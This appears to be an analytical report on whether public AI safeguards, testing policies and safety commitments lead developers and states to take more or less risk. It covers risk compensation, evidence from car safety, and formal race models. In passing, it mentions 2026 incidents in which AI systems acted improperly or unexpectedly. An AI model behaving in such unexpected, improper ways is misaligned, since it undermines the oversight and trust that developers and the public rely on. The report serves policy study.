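# Do visible AI safeguards and safety claims change how much risk developers and governments take?

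## The question, its terms and what counts as evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, do part of their safety work in public. They publish rules for testing new models, report the results, give outside evaluators access and sometimes withhold a model from ordinary customers. They also make promises about how they will respond if a model turns out to be dangerous. These measures may protect people directly. They may also change how much risk the company and its rivals take next, and how much risk governments take when deciding whether to step in. Taking risk here means developing, releasing or using AI faster, or with less testing and protection, than they otherwise would.

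### Safeguards and claims

A visible safeguard is a safety measure that outsiders can see. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only approved security partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, 2026).

A safety claim is a public statement that a system is safe enough, or that a developer will act in a stated way to keep it safe. Executives of six technology companies made one in September 2026, when they signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor working inside the company would be a safeguard rather than a claim.

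Many published policies are both safeguards and safety claims. They are usually built from if-then commitments, which the researcher Holden Karnofsky formalised: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies follow these policies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) attributed this partly to the complexity and variety of AI systems and the infrastructure around them, and warned that unverifiable claims could worsen a race in which developers sacrifice safety for a competitive edge.

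### Four possible responses

A rival may adopt a comparable safeguard, which this report calls matching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect this: once a company has committed to a measure, its competitors can no longer easily call it impractical, and they can copy the wording of the commitment. Companies may also match to protect their reputation with recruits and regulators. Governments can write the practice into law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office.

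The same competitive pressure can pull standards down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to release sooner. Its expected market position improves, its competitors' positions worsen, and they cut their own testing to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same competitive position, with less safety than they wanted. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete just as hard without this happening much, because regulators can refuse a drug and courts can make its maker pay damages. So companies will probably match a competitor's stronger safeguards only if somebody rewards those safeguards or punishes their absence.

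Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer, or makes it seem safer. The idea comes from research on injuries, especially car safety. One explanation is that people have a target level of risk and return to it. Another treats the extra risk as an ordinary economic choice, since people expect less harm from acting boldly when an activity is safer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by James Hedlund, which found the effect in some settings and not in others. It depended on whether people could see the measure, how much they thought it protected them, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. A frontier developer seems to meet all four conditions, since it knows its own safeguards, believes in them to some degree, wants to release early and sets its own schedule.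 A government might also compensate by putting off regulation because company testing looks adequate. But Hedlund studied personal injury, whereas releasing a model mostly puts people outside the company at risk.

A related argument is that a safety measure can increase harm even if it doesn't lead anyone to take more risk. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she falls. Similarly, if a safety measure only delays an AI system's first serious failure while the system keeps growing more powerful, the failure does more damage when it comes. The conclusion follows only if a failure will happen anyway, since chalk that gets the climber safely to the top helps her.

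A party exploits restraint when it takes advantage of another's slower pace, as when one lab holds back a model and a rival takes the customers left waiting. Grey and Segerie describe the incentive as free-riding, in which each company or country gains when others spend on safety but would prefer not to pay for it itself. Exploiting restraint and risk compensation look much alike in the data because both appear as faster releases or shorter tests, so telling them apart requires evidence about a company's reasons. A company that compensates believes the danger has shrunk, whereas one that exploits restraint may think the danger is unchanged and see a chance to gain from a rival's delay.

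Finally, a safeguard or safety claim may change nothing. The company might have done the same thing anyway, rivals may not believe the claim, or the safeguard may be mostly for display. On this last possibility, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) draws on older sociological work about organisations that "decouple" the structure they show to the world from the work they do. Companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially in this way because pausing development is costly.

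### Costly signals and stability

Whether rivals believe a promise depends on what breaking it would cost. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because it would be expensive for an actor who did not mean it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts such signals by when the sender pays:

- tying hands, where the price falls due only if the sender breaks its word, as with a public commitment to test models;
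- sunk costs, paid at the start, such as building test facilities;
- installment costs, paid over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, paid up front but recoverable later, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

The size of the cost matters more than its type. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by breaking a promise to delay a model, but lose $1 billion through damage to its reputation. An insincere company would make that promise as readily as a sincere one, so rivals learn almost nothing from it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem for promises between states and add two difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial once AI has made breaking the promise much more rewarding, and the leaders who sincerely made the promise may leave office. Both difficulties also apply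 to companies.

Promises are also only one source of information about intent. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues for a wider view that includes both what organisations reveal through their ordinary work and deliberate steps such as agreeing to audits.

A situation is stable when no party gains by speeding up or acting first. A slowdown is stable if each lab would do no better by breaking away while the others hold back. Between states, acting first can also mean attacking. Patell and Guest discuss the possibility that a country which expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival might strike before the rival finishes building it. A costly signal can support stability by making betrayal unprofitable, but a sincere company can send one and still be overtaken.

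### What outsiders can observe

The effect of a safeguard is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the safeguard. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so every estimate of the effect relies partly on a guess, and even what was observed must be interpreted carefully.

Testing time is the most natural measure of caution, but it is easy to misread. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers had only days for the later model o3. People involved complained that the work was less thorough, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests. Both accounts may be right, and the number of days alone cannot show how much of the reduction came from less thorough work and how much from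 automation.

The reported length of a testing period also depends on when the count starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes minimum waiting periods and notes that one could count from the first saved version of a model, the final version, or any version similar enough to the one the company deploys. A company that tested early versions for ten weeks and the final one for three days could truthfully report either figure. For outside evaluators, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found testing windows that ran from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days, and some evaluators get no access before release. More time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, then debug and repeat them.

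Release dates are public and exact, but a delay may reflect a bad test result, a shortage of computing power or a marketing plan. A company can also limit access to a model by restricting who can use it or how much evaluators can see, which ranges from the model's answers alone to its internal workings. Neither restriction shows how fast the company is developing its next model.

Policy text is easier to collect, but readers can miss changes to it. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks and judged that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. In Zhu's study, language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address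 or under the same version label, which makes changes hard to date. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

The speed of progress is the outcome that matters most to the argument about racing. Outsiders infer it mainly from released models' scores on standard tests, so they miss anything a company uses only in-house. Chips, data and new research ideas also affect the speed of progress.

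### How to get from an observation to a cause

A before-and-after comparison tests whether one of these outcomes changed once the safeguard appeared. It can establish the order of events and the size of the change. But it assumes that the outcome would have stayed at its earlier level without the safeguard, which is a poor assumption in an industry where nearly everything changes within a year.

Measuring whether companies kept their promises doesn't show whether the promises changed their behavior. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and the average score was 53%. All 16 satisfied the item on reporting what their models can do, but the researchers note that the market already gives companies a clear incentive to report this. A company can therefore keep a promise that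 had no effect on what it did. Because the scores rely on public disclosures, a company can also score zero on something it does but doesn't disclose.

Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the researcher sets the conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which an unsafe move brought faster progress and a higher chance of a private setback. They varied only the maximum size of that chance, so a difference between groups would have been evidence of its effect. Their preregistered comparison, between maximums of 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. Players did choose unsafe moves more often after an opponent had done so. This is weaker evidence of a cause, however, because the researchers had not set the opponents' moves and turned to this pattern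 only after the planned tests showed no significant effect. The players were also not running AI companies, and people who do may behave differently.

A formal model makes the reasoning explicit and shows what follows if its assumptions hold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a lab at full speed puts half its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, and that it builds AI better than top human experts in 18 months. Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe at each level of capability, but the lab then spends more months at each level. The model can be used to calculate which effect is larger for given numbers, but it provides no evidence that those numbers are right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about race models and experiments generally,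 saying that they apply to real development only to the extent that their assumptions do.

### A worked example

Suppose lab A publishes a safety policy, and over the following year its rival, lab B, cuts the time it spends testing a new model from 12 weeks to 8. A before-and-after comparison would put the policy's effect at minus four weeks, but the comparison alone doesn't show that B exploited A's restraint.

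Suppose testing time also fell at other labs that A's policy could not have affected, from 12 weeks to 7, perhaps because automated tests improved.

| | Before the policy | After the policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | −4 |
| Unaffected labs | 12 weeks | 7 weeks | −5 |
| Estimated effect on B | | | +1 |

The unaffected labs indicate what B would have done if A had published nothing. Their testing time fell by five weeks, so B's would presumably have fallen by five weeks too, from 12 to 7. It fell only to 8, so the estimated effect of the policy is (8 − 12) − (7 − 12) = +1 week. Although B tested for less time than before, it seems to have mildly matched A's restraint rather than exploited it.

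Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that B and the other labs would have followed the same trend without the policy, and that the policy didn't affect the other labs. A small error in the second assumption can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the other labs did notice A's policy, and two of the five weeks they cut were an attempt to exploit it. The general trend was then a cut of only three weeks, so B would have tested for 9 weeks without the policy, and the policy shortened B's testing by one week.

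### Why AI rarely allows the comparison

That error is hard to avoid in AI. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and a published policy reaches all of them on the same day. They also face the same scrutiny. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all working on stronger tests in late 2026, so none of them can serve as a baseline for the others. Smaller companies may be less affected, but they differ from the leading developers in other ways. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

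The samples are also small. Zhu compared two styles of announcing policy changes and found that the rates of unannounced change differed by eight percentage points, but with only eight pairs of documents, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Then there is everything else that happens at the same time. Researchers call an outside cause that moves along with the one they are studying a confounder, and in AI three sorts keep recurring:

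- Incidents. The White House document of September 2026 came after a series of cases in which AI systems had acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with outside evaluators in the wake of those cases. If a third company now hires an evaluator, it may be matching them, honouring the document or reacting to the incidents.
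- Laws. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. A company that starts explaining its revisions may be obeying the statute rather than following a competitor. Similarly, a presidential order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, so longer delays after that date need not be a response to any company's safeguard.
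- New models. A more capable model can prompt both the safeguard and the response. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do to software, and R&D World reported that the arrival of more powerful models had rattled Washington before the June order. Officials may have reacted to the restriction, or to the capability that led to it, and the dates fit both readings.

Some evidence can still narrow the possibilities. If a rival copies an unusual clause from A's policy, imitation is a better explanation than a general tightening of standards. If B had scheduled a shorter test before A announced anything, A's policy did not cause it. Companies hold most documents of this kind internally. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and whether they acted differently than they would have without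 it. A company would have reason to make itself look good in such a report, but only the company knows what its plans were before the announcement.

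## Risk compensation: car safety and a model of one developer

Car safety is the most studied case of risk compensation, and researchers have argued about it for fifty years. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study concluding that these rules had not saved lives.

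### Peltzman's study and the dispute over it

Peltzman compared US accident data from 1947 to 1972 across years and places, a method he later described in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. A research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without seat belts and couldn't find any benefit from the regulation. Engineering studies had implied that annual deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17%. The finding Peltzman was surest of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

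He explained this by saying that drivers accept a higher chance of dying in exchange for a quicker or more exciting trip. A seat belt makes fast or careless driving less deadly, so they do more of it. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, points out that the theory doesn't predict how much more, and that drivers may still end up safer than before. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further. He held that people return to a target level of risk, so a safety device has no lasting effect unless it changes that target. Vrolix reports a common complaint that Wilde never explained how to measure the target.

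Pedestrian deaths can test Peltzman's explanation, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians from bolder drivers. Peltzman found that deaths shifted from car occupants to pedestrians and that accidents damaging property increased. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, replied that Peltzman had grouped different road users together and used poor proxies. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed the misleading proxies, he found, using Peltzman's own model, that regulation had reduced deaths.

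Robertson (1981), in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States*, then used more detailed data, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He credited the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths, and found that regulated cars also had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Peltzman's explanation predicts more of these collisions, but the finding doesn't quite refute him. The rules covered brakes as well as belts, and better brakes would protect pedestrians even if drivers had become a little bolder. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data over time, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it.

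Experiments measure the change in behaviour more directly. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch study in which researchers asked people who habitually drove without a seat belt to wear one. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and braked later. Because the same people drove both with and without the belt, it is a plausible cause of the difference. But they were an unusual group and knew they were being studied.

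A formula on the traffic-safety site Science Serving Society puts all these results on one scale:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes their behaviour

If f is 0, people drive as they did before. If f is −1, they take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain, which is what Peltzman found. If f is below −1, the safety measure makes things worse. Crandall and Graham's result puts f between −1 and 0, closer to 0.

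### Evidence from racing

The effect of safety features on driving is hard to isolate on ordinary roads, because weather, alcohol and the mix of vehicles also vary. NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, avoids much of this problem. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that NASCAR's cars are similar, the rules dictate the safety equipment, the drivers are all highly skilled and the races mostly take place in the dry.

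Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 to estimate that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Because a change in who was racing might have produced this result, they also followed five drivers with long careers and found that these drivers had more accidents as their cars became safer. The extra recklessness was too small to raise the number of injuries. If 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, and a 10% safer car means 10% less harm in each, total harm falls to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of its old level. This is a drop of 8.2% instead of 10%, so f is about −0.18 and the drivers gave back roughly a fifth of the gain.

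Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later change, the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains the driver's head and neck. They found more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews. The device doesn't protect those people, so the finding parallels Peltzman's claim about pedestrians.

The largest effect comes from Formula One, where *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average (f = −1). Drivers also responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in a crash than to safety changes in general.

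Some risk compensation seems to be real, but full compensation looks like the exception. To show that compensation exists, Sobel asks in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) how people would drive if their steering wheels had metal daggers sticking out of them. They would surely drive more slowly, but this doesn't tell us how much faster they drive because of a padded dashboard.

### Hedlund's four conditions

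The size of the effect varies with the safety measure. The four conditions in Hedlund's *Risky business* (2000) help explain why: visibility, belief in the protection, motive and control. A frontier developer meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

People are more likely to take extra risks in response to a protection they know about. Few drivers know how their steering column would behave in a crash, so few will speed up because of it. AI has few hidden protections of this kind, because a developer has to know about a safety technique in order to use it. The exceptions are protections that other people build. For example, if hospitals prepare better for an epidemic, an AI-assisted attack with a virus would do less harm, but a developer might never take this into account.

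The belief that a measure protects varies more, because the measure may protect a company in several ways. A filter on dangerous requests reduces the chance that a customer uses the model to hurt someone, and also the chance of a lawsuit or a scandal. A developer could therefore take more risk in response to a safeguard that greatly improves its legal position but does little to protect the public.

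Developers have a strong motive to release models sooner when safety improves, since an earlier release brings in revenue and customers. But that motive is weaker if something other than safety is delaying the release. A company waiting for more chips can't release its next model sooner just because a new safety technique works.

Developers have had slightly less control over their schedules since the presidential order of June 2026 on early government access. If a testing period were compulsory, a company couldn't compensate by shortening the test, but it could still do so in other ways, such as training a more powerful model.

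Even a developer that meets all four conditions may compensate less than a driver would. Most of the harm from an AI model would fall on outsiders, so its developer may already be taking large risks. If so, a new safeguard would lead it to take little extra risk.

### A model of one developer

Compensation can also go further than any of the driving studies found. *Notes on risk compensation* (trammell, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows this with a simple model of a single developer with no competitors.

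Other people first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses a level of capability, C, which stands for how powerful its AI is and how widely the AI is deployed. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. The developer's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. The constant k is the value the developer places on a world without AI, and it is positive if the developer prefers such a world to a catastrophe.

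The developer wants to make exp(−C/S) × (C + k) as large as possible. A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The best choice is where these are equal:

C + k = S, so C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer builds nothing. Otherwise the chance of survival is exp(−(S − k)/S). The table gives some values for this model and for a version in which capability cannot go above 3.

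| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1, capability capped at 3 | Survival, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

With k = 1 and no cap, every increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose S rises from 2 to 4. If the developer kept capability at 1, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. Doubling safety work would let it double capability at the old level of risk. But the developer weighs risk against C + k, so it doubles C + 1 from 2 to 4, which means tripling C from 1 to 3. Survival falls to 0.47. On the scale used for drivers, f is about −1.8.

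The developer's choice is rational. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. The people who did the safety work to prevent a catastrophe are worse off.

The result is easiest to understand at the top of the table, where AI is so dangerous that a developer that values the world as it is builds nothing and takes no risk. Safety work makes building AI worth the risk. Similarly, trammell remarks that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes.

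When k = 0, the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It doubles capability whenever safety work doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 0.37. Risk also stays constant in Wilde's theory, but there it is because people have a fixed level of risk they accept, and this developer has no such level. More safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is negative, meaning the developer prefers a catastrophe to no AI. With k = −1, the chance rises from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4.

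### What the result needs

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the developer can always gain by adding capability. In the capped column, which drops that assumption, safety work backfires until the developer reaches the cap. Beyond that point, the developer gains nothing from more capability, so extra safety raises survival. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Passengers would gain very little from reckless flying, so when planes became safer, the risk on each flight fell. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, and Trammell suggests that this is why racing shows more compensation than ordinary driving. That explanation fits the Formula One study better than it fits Sobel and Nesbit's estimate of about a fifth.

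The model also assumes that survival depends only on the ratio of C to S, so doubling safety work has the same effect as halving capability. This is a strong assumption, but the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. In a reply to a comment, trammell tries 1 − C²/S, which makes small amounts of capability almost harmless. With k = 0, survival is again constant, this time at two thirds. With k = 1, safety work still lowers survival, but by less, from 0.80 at S = 5 to 0.75 at S = 16. The result could reverse for safety work that protects modest systems without making very powerful ones any safer, and the post recommends looking for work of this kind.

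If outsiders did safety work after the developer had fixed its plans, compensation would offset none of the benefit. Real developers revise their plans after a delay, so outside safety work makes the world safer for a while even if compensation is eventually complete. The delay also makes compensation hard to notice, because a safety paper from last month won't have changed any release dates yet. The model leaves out competitors, who give a developer further reasons to respond, and the possibility that a developer does less safety work of its own because others are doing it.

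A commenter on the post raised the objection that matters most for AI. Developers can compensate only if safety concerns are already holding them back a good deal, which the commenter called "meaningful restraint." If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up and is simply good. The commenter thought the industry was in that position at the time and might always be.

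The commenter also doubted that safety work would do much harm even if developers did hold back. In that situation, the greatest danger comes from the least worried developer, which will go ahead while the others wait. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one developer will be far less worried than the rest.

In reply, trammell agreed that there was little restraint and that the condition therefore mostly failed. The edited introduction now says it is not obvious whether risk compensation is important for AI. But trammell thought the condition had a good chance of holding later, when a developer might be able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. The developer would then have much more to gain by going further, and safety concerns might be the main thing stopping it.

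Events since that 2024 exchange have given trammell's position more support. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to approved security partners because of what the model could do, giving up sales for the sake of safety. If better safeguards lead a company to release such a model more widely, that will be risk compensation as the one-developer model describes it. The wider release might still be the right decision, because customers also benefit from AI, and the one-developer model counts AI's benefits only through the developer's payoff.

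### When safety work only delays a failure

*AI Safety*, the paper with the rock climber and her chalk, arrives at a similar conclusion without anyone becoming bolder. Its authors, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, give the argument four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
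2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together these imply that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The philosophers don't apply this conclusion to all safety work. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't let them become more dangerous.

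The argument depends heavily on whether failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure an AI system will certainly fail early and do 10 units of damage. With the measure, the system becomes three times as powerful before any failure, and a failure would do 30 units of damage. If failure is still certain, the measure triples the damage. But if the measure gives the system some chance of never failing, the expected damage is 30 times the remaining chance of failure, so the measure is worth having whenever that chance is below one third.

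Whether failure is certain in the long run depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failure in a given year if none has happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 10%, the chance of getting through 50 years without a failure is about 0.5%. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 81%. So the premise that failure is certain amounts to a claim that safety work can't keep lowering the hazard rate fast enough.

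The paper gives three reasons to believe this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits how reliable the measures can be. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, which isn't needed to cause damage. And even if AI became as good at preventing harm as at causing it, harm would sometimes prevail by chance. These are good reasons to expect safety work to be difficult, but they don't establish that the hazard rate has a floor. In answer to one objection, the philosophers themselves say that a superintelligent AI might ignore us, so complete confidence in a final catastrophe isn't warranted. The same sort of doubt applies to a failure that kills 10,000 people, although that is a much lower threshold.

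Their best defence is that certainty isn't needed if the damage can grow without limit. If the later failure would be a thousand times worse, the safety measure has to bring the chance of failure below one in a thousand. This argument holds only while AI keeps becoming more powerful. If developers stop at some level, a failure in twenty years is no worse than a failure in ten, so the delay is pure gain.

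The premise that a more powerful first failure makes the world worse is not always true. The paper illustrates this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. The philosophers answer that we are rarely so sure of what comes later, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent the next one. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. This last point again involves risk compensation, because the extra funding depends on how safe AI seems.

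### Real and believed safety

A developer responds to how safe it believes it is, even if that differs from the actual safety on which the chance of a catastrophe depends. The psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg made this distinction for roads, calling the two subjective and objective safety. In Vrolix's account of his theory, better visibility at a junction increases objective safety, but it can cause more accidents if subjective safety increases even more and drivers speed up.

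When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, drivers believed they were in greater danger and took more care. According to Building Speed, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and deaths were back at their old level after two years. People had become used to the new side of the road.

In the one-developer model the two kinds of safety come apart neatly. The developer sets C = S − k using the amount of safety work it believes in, and the real amount then determines survival. With k = 1:

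| | Developer believes S = 2 and chooses C = 1 | Developer believes S = 4 and chooses C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real S = 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Real S = 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Survival always rises with real safety if the developer's belief stays the same, as each column shows, and always falls with believed safety if real safety stays the same. It is lowest, at 0.22, when the developer trusts a safeguard that does nothing, and highest when the developer doesn't know about a real improvement or doesn't credit it. Klebelsberg expected danger to grow only when people overestimated their safety, but here survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47 even when the developer is right about how much safety there is in both cases.

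The post concludes that safety researchers should prefer work whose benefits developers underestimate. This advice is awkward for anyone who has to persuade a developer to adopt the work. It is easier to follow a commenter's suggestion to tell people when they greatly overestimate how much a measure has reduced risk. The post also recommends testing models for dangerous abilities, an area where developers underrate the danger. It also favors rules that require more safety work while capping capability, since a cap stops the developer from responding to the added safety by building more capable models.

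Developers can find it hard to tell whether a training method has made a model safer or only made them believe it is safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable in ordinary use. Trammell suggests that this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. If the method also prevents rare and serious failures, those companies are in the bottom right of the table. If it mainly improves everyday behaviour, they are closer to the top right. Ordinary use would look much the same to them in either case.

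## Models of races between developers or states

The one-developer model leaves out rivals. A developer that slows down may lose its lead, and one that speeds up puts its rivals as well as itself at risk of a disaster. Economists and political scientists have built several models of such races over the past decade. In most, developers take more risk when they badly want to avoid losing. The models differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. This matters for visible safeguards because a published test report or an outside evaluator often reveals a developer's progress.

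### Seeing a rival's capability

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that bitter rivals are more likely to cause a disaster if they know each other's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same result as a special case of a broader model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*.

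In this model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with a fixed capability and picks a level of safety from 0, where using the technology is certain to end in disaster, to 1, where it carries no danger. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety. In the 2016 version, the state with the higher performance always wins, and only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the two states.

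If both states know that one leads by a gap d, and d is smaller than their enmity e, the leader sets its safety at d/e. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety of 0.25 and wins, with a 75% chance of disaster. This is the highest safety at which the laggard has no reason to overtake. The laggard gets (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05 by letting the leader win, and it could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.05, which would be worth no more. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the laggard would overtake with a safety of almost 0.1. With a gap of 0.6, the leader would choose a safety of 0.75, and with no gap, safety would fall to zero.

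When neither state can see the other's capability, each chooses its level of safety based on its own capability. A capable state expects to win and gives up part of its advantage for safety, so most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak. If capabilities vary widely, races between two weak states are less common than races between two evenly matched ones, so secrecy is safer than openness.

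The assumption that the better performer always wins does a lot of work here. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a chance of winning that depends on the lead in performance:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly safe. Disclosure then does more good than harm, since some states learn that they are far apart and compete less. When m is high, the risks taken by states that learn they are close outweigh this benefit. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, disclosure was safer until m reached about 6, and secrecy was safer above that.

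The race is also more dangerous if the overall risk depends on the loser's safety as well as the winner's, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This is closer to the case of AI, where every frontier lab runs models that could fail.

The researchers illustrate the model with one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik showed the two countries that they were close rivals, and the space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases fit the model,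 but each has other explanations, and building missiles quickly isn't quite the same as building them unsafely.

### Rivals that have fallen behind

Being tied with a rival is the most dangerous position when the better performer always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that it may be the safer position in a race that lasts several rounds. In the model, each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, sees its rival's level, and has some chance of moving up each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

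A state at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version at fairly low risk. A state at level 1 can only deploy a version at the edge of its knowledge, so it must either wait or gamble. It waits if enmity is moderate or its version probably wouldn't work, and gambles if enmity is high and its version is reasonably effective. The leader may take more risk in response to the gamble. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it gains a version it can deploy with less danger.

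So disclosure showing that a laggard is one step behind could lead it to take less risk in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model but more in this one. The difference depends on whether the laggard believes a reckless attempt could still win.

### How much of a safety gain competition cancels

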